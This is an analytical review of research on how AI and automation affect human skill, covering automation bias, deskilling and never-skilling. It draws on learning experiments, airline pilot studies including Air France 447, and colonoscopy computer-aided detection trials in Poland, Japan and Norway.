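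Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85 of every 100 tumours. She then starts using an AI system that marks suspicious areas but misses 10 of the 100 tumours. Because she now only glances at unmarked scans, she misses 8 of those 10, an example of automation bias. If the system breaks down in its first week, she will find 85 out of 100 again. If it breaks down five years later and she finds only 70, she has lost skill. Making her record her own opinion before she sees the AI's marks might correct the bias, but only practice would deal with the lost skill.

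Over-reliance and deskilling can occur separately. If a machine were always right, trusting it would never lead to a mistake, but people who relied on it would still stop practising. Each may also contribute to the other, though writers disagree about how. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, attributes deskilling to the accumulation of many small acts of deference, each of them reasonable. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the medical literature, found that some articles described over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others as a consequence.

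*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a precise definition of the lasting effect:

λ = (unaided performance after a period with the machine) − (unaided performance after the same period without it)

A negative λ means that the machine has left people less able than they would have been if they had never had it. For a veteran whose skill would have stayed level, this is the same as being less able than before. But a learner can improve every year and still end up far below the level that ordinary practice would have produced.

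### Newcomers who never learn

Never-skilling occurs when newcomers fail to acquire a skill because a machine does the work they would have learned from. Natali and colleagues call it "upskilling inhibition". Medical trainees learn by taking on gradually harder cases under supervision, and other professions train people in similar ways. Beginners start with routine tasks that a senior colleague can check quickly, and these are also among the easiest to automate. An employer can automate them without intending to end anyone's training.

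Greengrass suggests that relying on AI may leave gaps in doctors' skills where those skills matter most. Doctors build "illness scripts", mental outlines of how a disease usually presents, by working out which of several diseases a patient has. AI helps most in ambiguous cases, so the scripts for those cases are the least likely to form. The sense of what is normal, which doctors need to spot anomalies, would also be less likely to develop.

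Most of the evidence comes from short experiments on learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had American adults solve 12 fraction problems, some with a chatbot and some without, then took the chatbot away without warning and gave everyone three more. Those who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the last three, against 74 per cent for the rest. The true gap is probably smaller, because the researchers had dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and weak participants with a chatbot could avoid being dropped by asking it for answers. In a second experiment, which had 585 people and used an unaided test at the start to screen them, chatbot users solved 71 per cent and the rest 77 per cent.

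Automation bias cannot explain the gap in these experiments, because the chatbot had the correct solutions and nobody had it during the final test. Months of disuse cannot explain it either, because the sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The adults had presumably been taught fractions at school, so those who used the chatbot probably missed a chance to refresh the skill rather than learn it for the first time. They probably also became somewhat less willing to try, since they skipped more problems, though in the second experiment that difference could have been chance.

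How people used the chatbot mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people with no chatbot. People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, but the groups' scores had been similar at the start.

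*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) found less harm with a different design. Its assistant also helped with fractions, but gave a complete answer only when explicitly asked. Among participants who had only the assistant, fewer than 40 per cent ever asked for a complete answer. This group later solved 62 per cent of the test problems unaided, against 65 per cent for people who had practised without the assistant, a difference well within chance. Some participants also got a short note after each problem about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. The notes roughly halved the odds that they would ask for an answer and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about half, although the evidence for the second effect was weak.

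*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. They worked alone first, then for 20 minutes with or without on-demand hints, then alone again. Everyone got faster at placing objects correctly, but the rate rose by 1.95 objects a minute for people without hints and by 1.32 for those who could buy hints cheaply. The statistical support for that gap is weak, but it illustrates the purpose of λ, because testing only the second group before and after would have shown an improvement and missed the gap.

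Wu and colleagues also estimated that people who spent more of their time reasoning on their own gained more skill. Once they accounted for this, the number of hints people asked for made no clear difference. So the third premise holds where people take finished answers, but much less where they keep doing the thinking. However, none of these experiments lasted longer than about an hour, and none of the participants were training for a profession.

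### A field of 1,000 experts

Never-skilling can leave a profession without experts even if no one in it loses skill. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, each works for 30 years, and their ages are evenly spread. About 33 retire each year and about 33 qualify. Now suppose AI takes over the work that juniors did, and the number who qualify immediately falls to five a year.

The field now shrinks by about 28 people a year. After 15 years, half the original experts have retired and 75 new ones have joined, which leaves 575. After 30 years, all the original experts have retired and 150 people remain. The number then stays at 150, because the size of the field in the long run equals the yearly intake times the length of a career.

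The result depends on the assumptions, some of which an institution can change.

| What happens | Experts after 15 years | Experts after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Five qualify each year | 575 | 150 |
| Fifteen qualify each year | 725 | 450 |
| Five qualify each year, and everyone works 35 years | about 742 | about 317 |
| Five qualify each year for ten years, then 33 again | about 717 | about 717 |

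In the last row, restoring the old intake after ten years stops the decline, but the field does not start to recover for another 20 years because each new group only replaces the people retiring. It gets back to 1,000 in year 40, when the last of the small intakes retires. To recover sooner, it would have to train more people than it ever did before, with fewer experts to teach them.

The decline could be worse than this illustration suggests. Real professions often have many older members, and if half of the experts were within ten years of retirement, their number would fall to about 550 in ten years instead of 15 years. The illustration also counts people as experts from the day they qualify and assumes that nobody's skill fades. However, a field in which AI does the routine work may need fewer experts, and a committee of 150 could review a national target. But if the field works in 500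 clinics, most clinics would have no expert to spot the troubling cases that such a review has to count.

An institution that tracked the average experience of its staff would see nothing wrong for a long time. The average rises from 15 years to about 20 after 15 years of small intakes, because the people it didn't hire would all have been young.

### Why the loss can go unseen

Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that individuals may also not realise they have lost skill. A surgeon who operates every day with an AI assistant has stopped doing some of the thinking, but her operations still go well, so she has less obvious reason to doubt her skill than if she had stopped operating. Learners may mistake the ease of assisted work for understanding. Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect their users' skill, and they offered the idea as a question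 for others to test.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI, concludes that performing well with assistance does not mean a person has kept the skill. Wu and colleagues predicted people's unaided speed from their speed in the middle phase of their experiment, when hints were available. The prediction was too high by 0.22 objects a minute for people who had used hints, and too low for people who had not. A manager who judged the unaided skill of staff by their assisted output would make the same error.

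It is harder to say whether people misjudge themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a 2026 paper on AI and self-assessment, reports a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people using a chatbot on law-school admission questions scored about 3 points higher than the norm but rated themselves about 4 points above their real scores. However, they were rating work they had done with the chatbot, and people can misjudge that work and still know their limits without a chatbot.

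Maier and colleagues tested the more relevant judgement by asking participants, before the unaided test, to predict how many of the six problems they would solve. They detected no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of these predictions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that assistance makes people worse at judging their own ability, because access to the assistant had not measurably harmed performance, so there was hardly any loss to overlook. The participants who had the assistant also knew from the start that they would be tested without it. The harm was larger in an earlier study by Bastani and colleagues, which Maier and colleagues cite. High-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse in a later exam, and did not recognise that they had.

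Two other findings suggest how people could fail to notice that they are losing skill. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people used AI on simple tasks considerably more often than other people predicted they themselves would, so someone may be giving up more practice than they think. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) suggests that when people move to a different kind of task, they judge their ability by their existing beliefs about themselves rather than by their recent performance. An expert who formed those beliefs before using AI might therefore keep them for years.

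People can misjudge their own skill even when no AI is involved. Gawron describes a 1973 study in which private and commercial pilots' assessments of their own skill had no relation to their performance on three test flights.

*AI as Teammate* takes the opposite view from Macnamara and colleagues. It calls deskilling the most visible of the harms it discusses, because a person's results fall below those of earlier assessments. That is true if someone assesses the person's unaided performance both before and after they start using the machine. Never-skilling, where a person never learns the skill, leaves no earlier result to compare with. A workplace that tests people only with the machine switched on would miss both deskilling and never-skilling.

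*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports on interviews and workshops with hospital staff who plan radiation treatment with an AI system. Some knew they had become slower without it, and one doctor made at least one plan a week by hand to stay in practice. But participants did not describe near-misses, or connect them with fading skill, until a colleague asked what would happen if the AI failed.

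## Evidence from airline pilots

Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades, so they are one of the best groups to study for lost skill. In a modern airliner, an autopilot moves the controls, a flight director shows the pilot which way to steer, and a flight management computer works out the route and tracks the aircraft along it. Researchers can switch these systems off in a simulator and see what the pilots can still do. They can also give pilots false readings, which comes close to testing whether they notice when a metric fails.

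Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, did both with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. A copilot working for the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and did not point out problems.

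### Flying without the automation

The researchers first tested hand-eye skill, or how well pilots scanned the instruments and moved the controls. They counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but most flew well that way. On the approach to the airport, they met all 48 altitude assignments and 45 of 48 speed assignments. They had more trouble when they had to break off the landing and climb away, a busier phase of flight. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director and 2 of 32 with it, according to the paper's table.

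The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight management computer. All of them had trained with beacons, but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune in a beacon, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but the pilots struggled to keep track of the flight. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read out from the chart. Seven misplaced the point at which they should have broken off the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

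About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots had stopped following the computer's progress in their daily work and lost the skill, while others had followed along and kept it. This would fit the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which people who did more of their own reasoning gained more skill. But the correlation comes from 16 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots who are easily distracted may also have been worse navigators all along.

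The study measures the pilots' unaided performance, but it cannot show how much of the weakness automation caused. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began working with automation, and the study had no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who had flown without it.

### Three false readings

A 747-400 monitors its own instruments and alerts the crew when one fails. The researchers disabled these alerts without telling the pilots, then introduced three faults. In the first, the pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude while the others stayed correct. In the second, only the pilot's heading indicator was wrong. In the third, they simulated a blockage in the pitot-static system, which measures air pressure outside the aircraft to calculate airspeed, so every airspeed display was wrong in the same way.

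| Pilots, of 16, who | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | False airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Looked at other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but they acted on it less reliably. All five pilots who did not look at another altimeter strayed from their altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who did look.

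The false airspeed had the most serious consequences. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up, which can happen if it flies too slowly. All but one of the pilots followed the false reading until the control column began to shake, the warning that a stall is near. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, as they should, but only five added power. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the rest had between four and 13.

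This fault is the closest of the three to proxy failure. A pilot with one bad altimeter can check another, but when every airspeed display depends on the same blocked system, their agreement is worthless as evidence. The pilot has to know roughly what speed to expect from the angle of the nose and the engine power, and trust that expectation over the displays. Managers are in a similar position if their dashboard, quarterly report and audit all use the same flawed proxy. The pilots also steered by the reading, and by keeping the displayed speed where they wanted it, they let the real speed drift towards a stall.

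The analogy has limits. The airspeed readings were false, whereas a proxy can fail even when every reading is accurate, as the 48-hour appointment figure did. The pilots needed the skill to check a reading, but they didn't have to ask whether airspeed was worth measuring. The shaking column also gave them an independent and unmistakable warning, while a hospital with a bad target may get no such warning for years. And the pilots knew they were in an experiment, so they probably expected something odd.

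Even so, the results make one version of the first premise less plausible. Long use of automation had not stopped these pilots from sensing that a reading was wrong. They had trouble working out what had failed and what to do in the meantime. If the same is true in institutions, experts who are out of practice might still complain that a figure looks wrong but be less able to show why.

Ordinary refresher training did not seem to help. Seven of the 16 pilots said their airlines at least sometimes had them practise with puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers only a few familiar failures.

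### Four months without flying

Casner and colleagues saw their results as support for a classic experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published in 1971, which found that people who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills much better than their memory for procedures. Casner and colleagues call these people pilots, but they were 26 undergraduates, according to *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA by Gardlin and Sitterley (1972) that summarises the experiment's original 1960 report.

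The students had four hours of classes and then either five or ten 50-minute sessions in a flight trainer. About 121 days later, they flew the same mission again. The share of procedural steps they got wrong rose by 20.1 percentage points among those who had had five sessions and by 16.5 points among those who had had ten. The loss was greatest for procedures they carried out when they did not also have to control the aircraft, and smallest for those they carried out while flying it. Their steering declined less. The students with ten sessions became significantly worse only at holding their airspeed, and both groups regained their steering skill within two to four sessions.

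These figures describe beginners, so they don't show how quickly a captain with thousands of hours forgets. Older studies of military pilots had mixed results. Gawron describes a 1973 test in which 15 naval aviators made simulated carrier landings. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those who were still flying, and a second year away made no further difference. But in a 1967 comparison, pilots who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies in everything from take-off to landing than pilots with regular flying duties. They were weakest at tasks that required taking in a lot of information quickly while working the controls.

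It is also unclear why procedures fade faster than steering. Gardlin and Sitterley argue that the two tasks differ mainly in organisation, not in kind, because the steps of a procedure are usually less closely connected than the movements of steering. If they are right, people may forget arbitrary sequences quickly but retain knowledge that makes sense to them. An expert might then still understand what a measure is for after she has forgotten the rules for collecting it. However, Casner's pilots had trouble following a route, which is hardly an arbitrary sequence.

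### Long-haul pilots and finer measurements

A larger study contradicts Casner and colleagues on hand-eye skill. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, without a flight director, along the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. The sample had about equal numbers of short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and leave most of the flying to the automation, so they get much less practice at landing.

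The long-haul pilots strayed further from the beams, and a pilot's fleet predicted performance better than any other factor the researchers considered. Recent practice was a significantly better predictor than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Haslbeck and Hoermann conclude that manual flying skill erodes without practice.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only large errors, while Haslbeck and Hoermann scored how far each pilot strayed on average. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within Casner and colleagues' limits. Casner and colleagues also had no short-haul pilots for comparison, and acknowledged that their pilots were somewhat rusty. Together, the studies suggest that experienced pilots lose some precision in hand flying, but that this rarely leads to a serious error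 when the pilot has little else to think about.

*Flying the Needles* compares long-haul and short-haul pilots, who differ in how often they fly as well as in how much they rely on the autopilot, so it cannot isolate the effect of automation. It also compares different people at one time, so it does not show any individual getting worse.

Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* reports that thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance on all five fell below the standard for an American airline transport pilot's certificate. Many had presumably met that standard earlier in their careers, which would make this closer to a before-and-after comparison than the other two studies. The pilots still believed they were highly skilled. This supports Macnamara and colleagues' suggestion that people may not realise they have lost a skill while automation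 compensates for the loss. The Flight Safety Foundation says some airlines added simulator sessions after the study to restore manual flying skills.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams recovered the flight recorders almost two years later. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority BEA, uses the recordings to reconstruct how the crew responded to unreliable airspeed readings.

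The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were flying the aircraft at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed shown on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, his colleague said "we've lost the speeds". But neither called for the standard procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gives the nose angle and engine power to set. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and stalled.

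By then the fault had nearly cleared. Each airspeed display had been wrong for about a minute at most. A stall warning now sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and he did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The crew therefore noticed the false reading almost at once, as Casner's pilots did, but failed to act on a true stall warning. BEA suggests that the pilot at the controls may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, partly because he mistook the shaking of the stall for a sign of high speed. The crew's disbelief was not unusual, since almost all crews who heard the stall warning in earlier incidents that BEA studied had found it surprising and irrelevant.

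The design of the stall warning made things worse. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wings' angle to the air as invalid and stopped the warning, even if the aircraft was deep in a stall. If the pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose, which silenced it. A pilot who took silence as a sign of safety would have learned to do the opposite of what was needed. This resembles proxy failure more closely than the blocked probes do, because the signal improved as the danger grew.

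The accident is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the pilots' skill. Neither copilot had ever trained at high altitude to fly by hand or to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised the procedure in a simulator a few months earlier, but not at high altitude and without the stream of error messages that appeared on the night of the accident. The crew seem never to have properly acquired the skill, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. BEA also stresses that they were startled and coordinated poorly, and either problem could cause a well-practised crew to fail.

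### A safeguard that existed on paper

BEA's findings about the organisations around the crew are more relevant to judging a measure. Airbus, Air France and the aviation authorities knew before the accident that ice could block the probes. They were working on better probes, and in the meantime they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no known incident had led to a serious departure from the flight path. But BEA examined incidents in which crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and found that none of the crews had carried out the emergency manoeuvre.

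The authorities had in effect treated a run of safe outcomes as proof that the safeguard worked. They had recorded the outcomes correctly, but the crews had come through safely without using the safeguard. Anyone trying to discover this would have needed to know what the crews had done. Crews' own reports were often too vague to show this, and investigators frequently had no cockpit recording or prompt testimony.

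Inspections had a similar weakness. The French authority carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated some 350,000 flights. Even when an inspection was unannounced, crews knew what the inspectors expected and generally managed to hide bad habits, so good behaviour during an inspection was a poor guide to behaviour on ordinary flights. Air France learned more from an internal review that followed several accidents and incidents. The review concluded that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills and that crews were often weak at understanding system failures.

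BEA adds that some inspectors had limited professional experience, which made it harder for them to detect an airline's weaknesses. This partly supports the first premise, because it implies that practised judgement helps people notice problems that a record of compliance doesn't show. But BEA does not suggest that automation caused the inspectors' lack of experience, and more inspectors with better information might have uncovered the same problems.

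### The safety record and current training

The rate of fatal airline accidents fell steeply over the decades in which automation spread. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) cites a 2019 assessment by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, that automation had generally made flying safer but had also reduced pilots' practice at flying by hand. More reliable engines, better training and careful accident investigation also helped reduce fatal accidents.

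Skill can decline while safety improves. Suppose automation reduces emergencies from 100 per million flights to 20, but pilots' skills fade, so that crews mishandle 10 per cent of emergencies instead of 5 per cent. Accidents still fall from five per million flights to two. An airline that looked only at its accident rate would miss the loss of skill. It would be right to keep the automation, but it would have even fewer accidents if it also maintained its pilots' skills.

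The accidents that remain often involve flying skill. Leonidov, who works for the airline VietJet Air, identified 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which airline crews lost control of a jet in flight. In 41 of them (56 per cent), investigators cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing, or wrong control inputs. But this category could include skilled pilots who were startled, and the figures do not show how often crews with the same weaknesses landed safely. Leonidov acknowledges that it is hard to isolate the effect of fading skills on accident rates.

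He also tries to calculate how often pilots need to practise. His model assumes that skill falls exponentially without practice:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−kt)

R(t) is the level of skill after time t, and k is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov sets the minimum acceptable skill at 80 per cent of the starting level. For the mental skills of manual flight, he uses a decline of about 30 per cent in four months, which makes k about 0.09 a month. A pilot would then fall below the minimum after about two and a half months. However, he attributes the 30 per cent figure to Casner and colleagues, who did not measure such a decline. They tested each pilot only once, while the pilots were flying regularly. The model may still be a reasonable sketch of forgetting, but the 30 per cent figure is not a sound basis for a training schedule.

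By late 2025, regulators had accepted that manual skills could fade but still left most practice up to the airlines. Training in preventing and recovering from a loss of control had been mandatory since 2019, and American and European airline pilots also had to pass yearly proficiency checks. But Leonidov found that the rules did not require pilots to practise manual flying more often than that, and that examiners did not consistently assess it separately from how pilots managed the automation. A pilot could pass by flying a short segment by hand, then fly very little by hand for the rest of the year.

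Regulators have encouraged more manual flying than they require. In 2013 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines include it in every pilot's refresher training, and in 2017 the American regulator advised airlines to let pilots disconnect the autopilot whenever it was safe. This practice should help with the loss of precision that Haslbeck and Hoermann found, but it may do little for the weaknesses that worried Casner and colleagues most, because a pilot can steer by hand while the computer still navigates and checks for instrument failures.

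## Evidence from medicine

Studies of pilots have rarely tested the same people before and after they began working with automation. Researchers can do this more easily with colonoscopy, because clinics routinely record the results of each procedure. During a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then looks for growths, or polyps, while withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the endoscopist usually removes them during the procedure. The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

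Computer-aided detection (CADe) marks possible polyps on the endoscopist's screen. Three studies published in 2025 and 2026 examined how well endoscopists perform without CADe after working with it. One found a marked decline and the other two found none.

### A decline in Poland

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed computer-aided detection (CADe) software for a trial in which it was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the installation with those from the "off" days in the three months after it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

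Their adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures to 22.4 per cent of 648. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), which is equivalent to a fall from 28.4 per cent to about 21.5 per cent. A comment published with the paper, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

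The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who went through the same months without CADe, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in ADR. The later patients included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger patients tend to have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both sex and age, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over, and they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. In her critique *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, thinks some of the difference between the groups probably remained after these adjustments. She also points out that the study had no data on how long the endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, and a hurried withdrawal can lower the ADR considerably.

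On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without CADe, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. But those totals exclude the screening procedures that the extra patients replaced, so the doctors may not have been much busier. The suspension may have affected the results more by changing which patients came.

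The results from the days with CADe are also puzzling. The ADR was 25.3 per cent, higher than on the "off" days but lower than the same doctors had achieved before they had any software. Either they had lost so much skill that CADe could not make up for it, or something else had lowered detection on all days. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation. They add that if exposure to CADe makes doctors worse without it, trials comparing doctors with and without CADe may have exaggerated its benefit, because the unaided doctors had already lost some skill. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had previously used CADe.

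The decline was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. The women performed about a quarter of the unaided procedures after the installation but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall in procedures that found an adenoma. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Some of this could be regression to the mean, in which people who do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next.

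### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Research on skill retention supports him, since well-learned skills fade slowly and even occasional practice slows the loss. These doctors still did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without CADe. If the software caused the fall, it more likely changed how they paid attention than made them forget how to recognise an adenoma.

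Two letters to the journal suggest how that might happen. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy images when they had AI support. They suspect that endoscopists start to look for the software's markings instead of polyps. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". In their view, a doctor who can rely on the software to spot polyps might put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. That could be a good exchange, but they offer no evidence that the Polish doctors had improved at anything.

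A habit of waiting for the machine differs somewhat from automation bias, because it continues after the machine is off, and from deskilling, because a doctor who became aware of it might be able to drop it within a day.

For advanced adenomas, the more dangerous growths, endoscopists found 0.062 per colonoscopy before CADe and 0.063 afterwards. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that such results are hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to 0.03, so the true number could have risen or fallen by almost half. The total number of adenomas per colonoscopy did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas also tend to be larger and easier to see, so a less attentive doctor would probably miss small adenomas first.

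In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and asked for rigorous trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### No decline in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed CADe in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. There were 53 endoscopists, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

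The researchers classed endoscopists as high detectors if their adenoma detection rate (ADR) was at least 25 per cent before computer-aided detection (CADe) was introduced, and as low detectors otherwise. They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, which compares results with an expected rate over time to show whether performance is drifting. In procedures without CADe, the high detectors improved over time and the low detectors did not change significantly.

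*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, welcomed this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It also acknowledged that the study took place at one centre and excluded beginners, and that the research team included developers of CADe systems. The editorial wrongly reported that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 endoscopists in that study were veterans.

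Three years is long enough for endoscopists to improve for reasons unrelated to CADe. The study had no comparison group that never used CADe, so it cannot show whether the endoscopists would have improved more without it.

The matching may not have been perfect either. In their letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noted that endoscopists had found 31 invasive cancers without CADe and 16 with it. They suggest that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones, and they question whether the ADR still tracks cancer prevention when CADe is in use. Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 20 millimetres across, too large for CADe to make much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways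 the matching had missed. That explanation defends CADe but weakens the study, which depends on the groups being alike.

### No decline in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Each endoscopist worked first without CADe, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

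The researchers replaced the adenoma detection rate with the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure is quicker to obtain because no laboratory has to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma. But the endoscopist estimates the polyp's size by eye, comparing it with an instrument in the picture, and estimates differ considerably between doctors.

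| Endoscopists | Before CADe | With CADe | After CADe | Odds ratio, after against before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Computer-aided detection (CADe) helped the less experienced endoscopists while they used it, but they showed no clear improvement or decline after it was removed. The experienced endoscopists showed no significant change at any point. Three of the six did better at the end than at the start, and three did worse.

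Pedersen and colleagues report neither learning nor deskilling. Their non-significant result does not, however, exclude a fall of about five percentage points in the experienced doctors' detection rate, nearly as large as the six-point fall in Poland. Before CADe, these doctors' polyp detection rate was 28.3 per cent, which corresponds to odds of 0.283/0.717, or about 0.395. Multiplying these odds by 0.76, the lower end of the confidence interval for the odds ratio, gives about 0.30, or a detection rate of 23.1 per cent.

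The result for the less experienced group is harder to interpret. Their patients in the last phase were older than in the first (median age 61 versus 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely, which could have hidden a small decline in skill, and the odds ratio of 1.03 does not adjust for them. Three of these endoscopists also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

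### Why the three studies may disagree

The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than the studies' conclusions do. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.53 to 0.89 in the Polish study and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced doctors in the Norwegian one, so both include odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.89. At the Norwegian starting rate, that would mean a fall of roughly two to five percentage points. If the effect were the same in both countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide between the two estimates about 7 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because the studies counted different things.

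| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 53, no novices | 13, of whom 6 experienced |
| Unaided procedures analysed | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| When doctors worked unaided | Before CADe, then on alternating days | In rooms without CADe, over three years | Before CADe, then after its removal |
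| What researchers counted | Procedures with an adenoma | Procedures with an adenoma | Procedures with a polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided detection | Fell | Held steady or improved | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise the timing. The Polish doctors were still using CADe on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A habit of waiting for the software might persist from one day to the next but disappear within weeks of the software being removed. But the Japanese doctors also alternated between working with and without CADe, and their unaided detection did not fall, so timing cannot be the whole explanation.

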